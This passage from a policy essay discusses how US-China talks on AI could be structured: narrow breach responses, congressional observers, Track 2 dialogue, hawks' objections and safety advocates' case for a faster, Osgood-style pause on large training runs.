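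A breach should trigger an automatic but narrow response. If inspectors found an undeclared data centre, for example, the other side could suspend the matching limit for 90 days while the inspections and the channel continued. A false alarm would interrupt one limit for three months rather than end the agreement. The 2015 Iran deal had a harsher version, which let any participant restore UN sanctions without the risk of a Russian or Chinese veto. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025, and Beijing and Moscow refused to accept the result. Beijing would therefore probably insist that both sides agree a breach had occurred before any suspension, which would let it block one. A compromise would let each side suspend its own obligations without the other's consent but not impose penalties.

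Legislators who hear about an agreement early are more likely to defend it. In 1985 the Senate set up a bipartisan group, including Sam Nunn, to observe the arms talks with Moscow. It approved the INF Treaty easily three years later, although Reagan's reputation and the favourable terms probably mattered more. A similar group for AI would need members from the committees on intelligence, commerce and the armed forces. Early briefings also give opponents time to organise, but Nitze's walk in the woods suggests that surprising them later is worse. Chinese negotiators would need to bring in the army and the security ministries for the same reason.

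Track 2 talks can keep some of the work going when officials stop meeting. The Brookings-Tsinghua group, which has met in neutral countries according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, continued after the Geneva channel lapsed. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes a visit to China, about two weeks before the May summit, to discuss loss of control. Experts in these talks cannot send an official warning, but they can keep definitions and test methods up to date until their governments want them. Xiao warns that researchers need assurance that taking part will not cause them trouble with later travel.

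These arrangements matter more because Trump leaves office in January 2029. He assured Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would have no trouble while both men stayed in power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### Why hawks think gradualism is a trap

American hawks worry that China will use a long series of talks to delay new restrictions while it catches up. The worry has some basis, because Trump has traded away or held back controls to protect his relationship with Xi. Washington can address this by refusing to pause export controls in return for Beijing attending talks. None of the steps before notice of training runs requires American companies to do less, so those steps would give China little extra time to catch up.

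The R Street Institute fears that talks will drift into enforceable limits, and notes that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention both began as talks. Agreements that served the United States well, including the INF Treaty, also began that way. Congress could guard against drift by requiring a vote before any binding limit takes effect.

Hawks also expect Chinese officials to learn more from technical meetings than they reveal. Jeannette Chu, a former American export-control official in Beijing, replies in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) that Washington can learn from talks where China is going, including its weaknesses and possibly how to exploit them. Her answer may reassure American hawks, but Chinese hawks could quote it as proof that the talks are a form of spying. A written list of permitted subjects, which each delegation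 clears with its own security services, would reassure both.

The danger of false comfort is more serious. A president could point to a working hotline and a declaration on human control as if they had made AI safe, and funding for defences might fall. Analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* doubted that the two sides would use the alert system effectively. Each government could reduce the risk of false comfort by publishing a yearly list of what it has confirmed about the other's conduct, and that list would be short in the first few years.

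### Why safety advocates think it is too slow

People who fear that AI could escape human control object instead that these steps would take too long. Five steps at a year each, starting in January 2027, would last until the end of 2031. Asia Society expects that building the basic arrangements alone will take at least one to two years. AI moves much faster. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by about 15% on benchmark scores in early 2026 and about 3% in October, according to China Daily. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) therefore called for the September talks to discuss a slower pace of development straight away.

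Governments can prepare several steps at once. Engineers can build and test monitoring equipment now, and lawyers can draft a limit long before either president would sign it. After a serious accident, leaders might suddenly want an agreement and could use one that was ready.

But preparation does not create trust, and if systems capable of giving one side a decisive lead arrive in two or three years, the two countries may still be doing no more than notifying each other of training runs. Neither government would approve limits today, so starting with them would not solve this. Osgood's procedure is a quicker option. Washington could require American companies to hold back their largest training runs for three months, announce the end date in advance and invite Beijing to match the pause in a way that satellites and power records could partly confirm. If Beijing did nothing, the United States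 would have lost at most three months of a lead that McGuire puts at about eight. American hawks would say that is too much to give up for a gesture, and Trump has shown no sign of wanting to make it.
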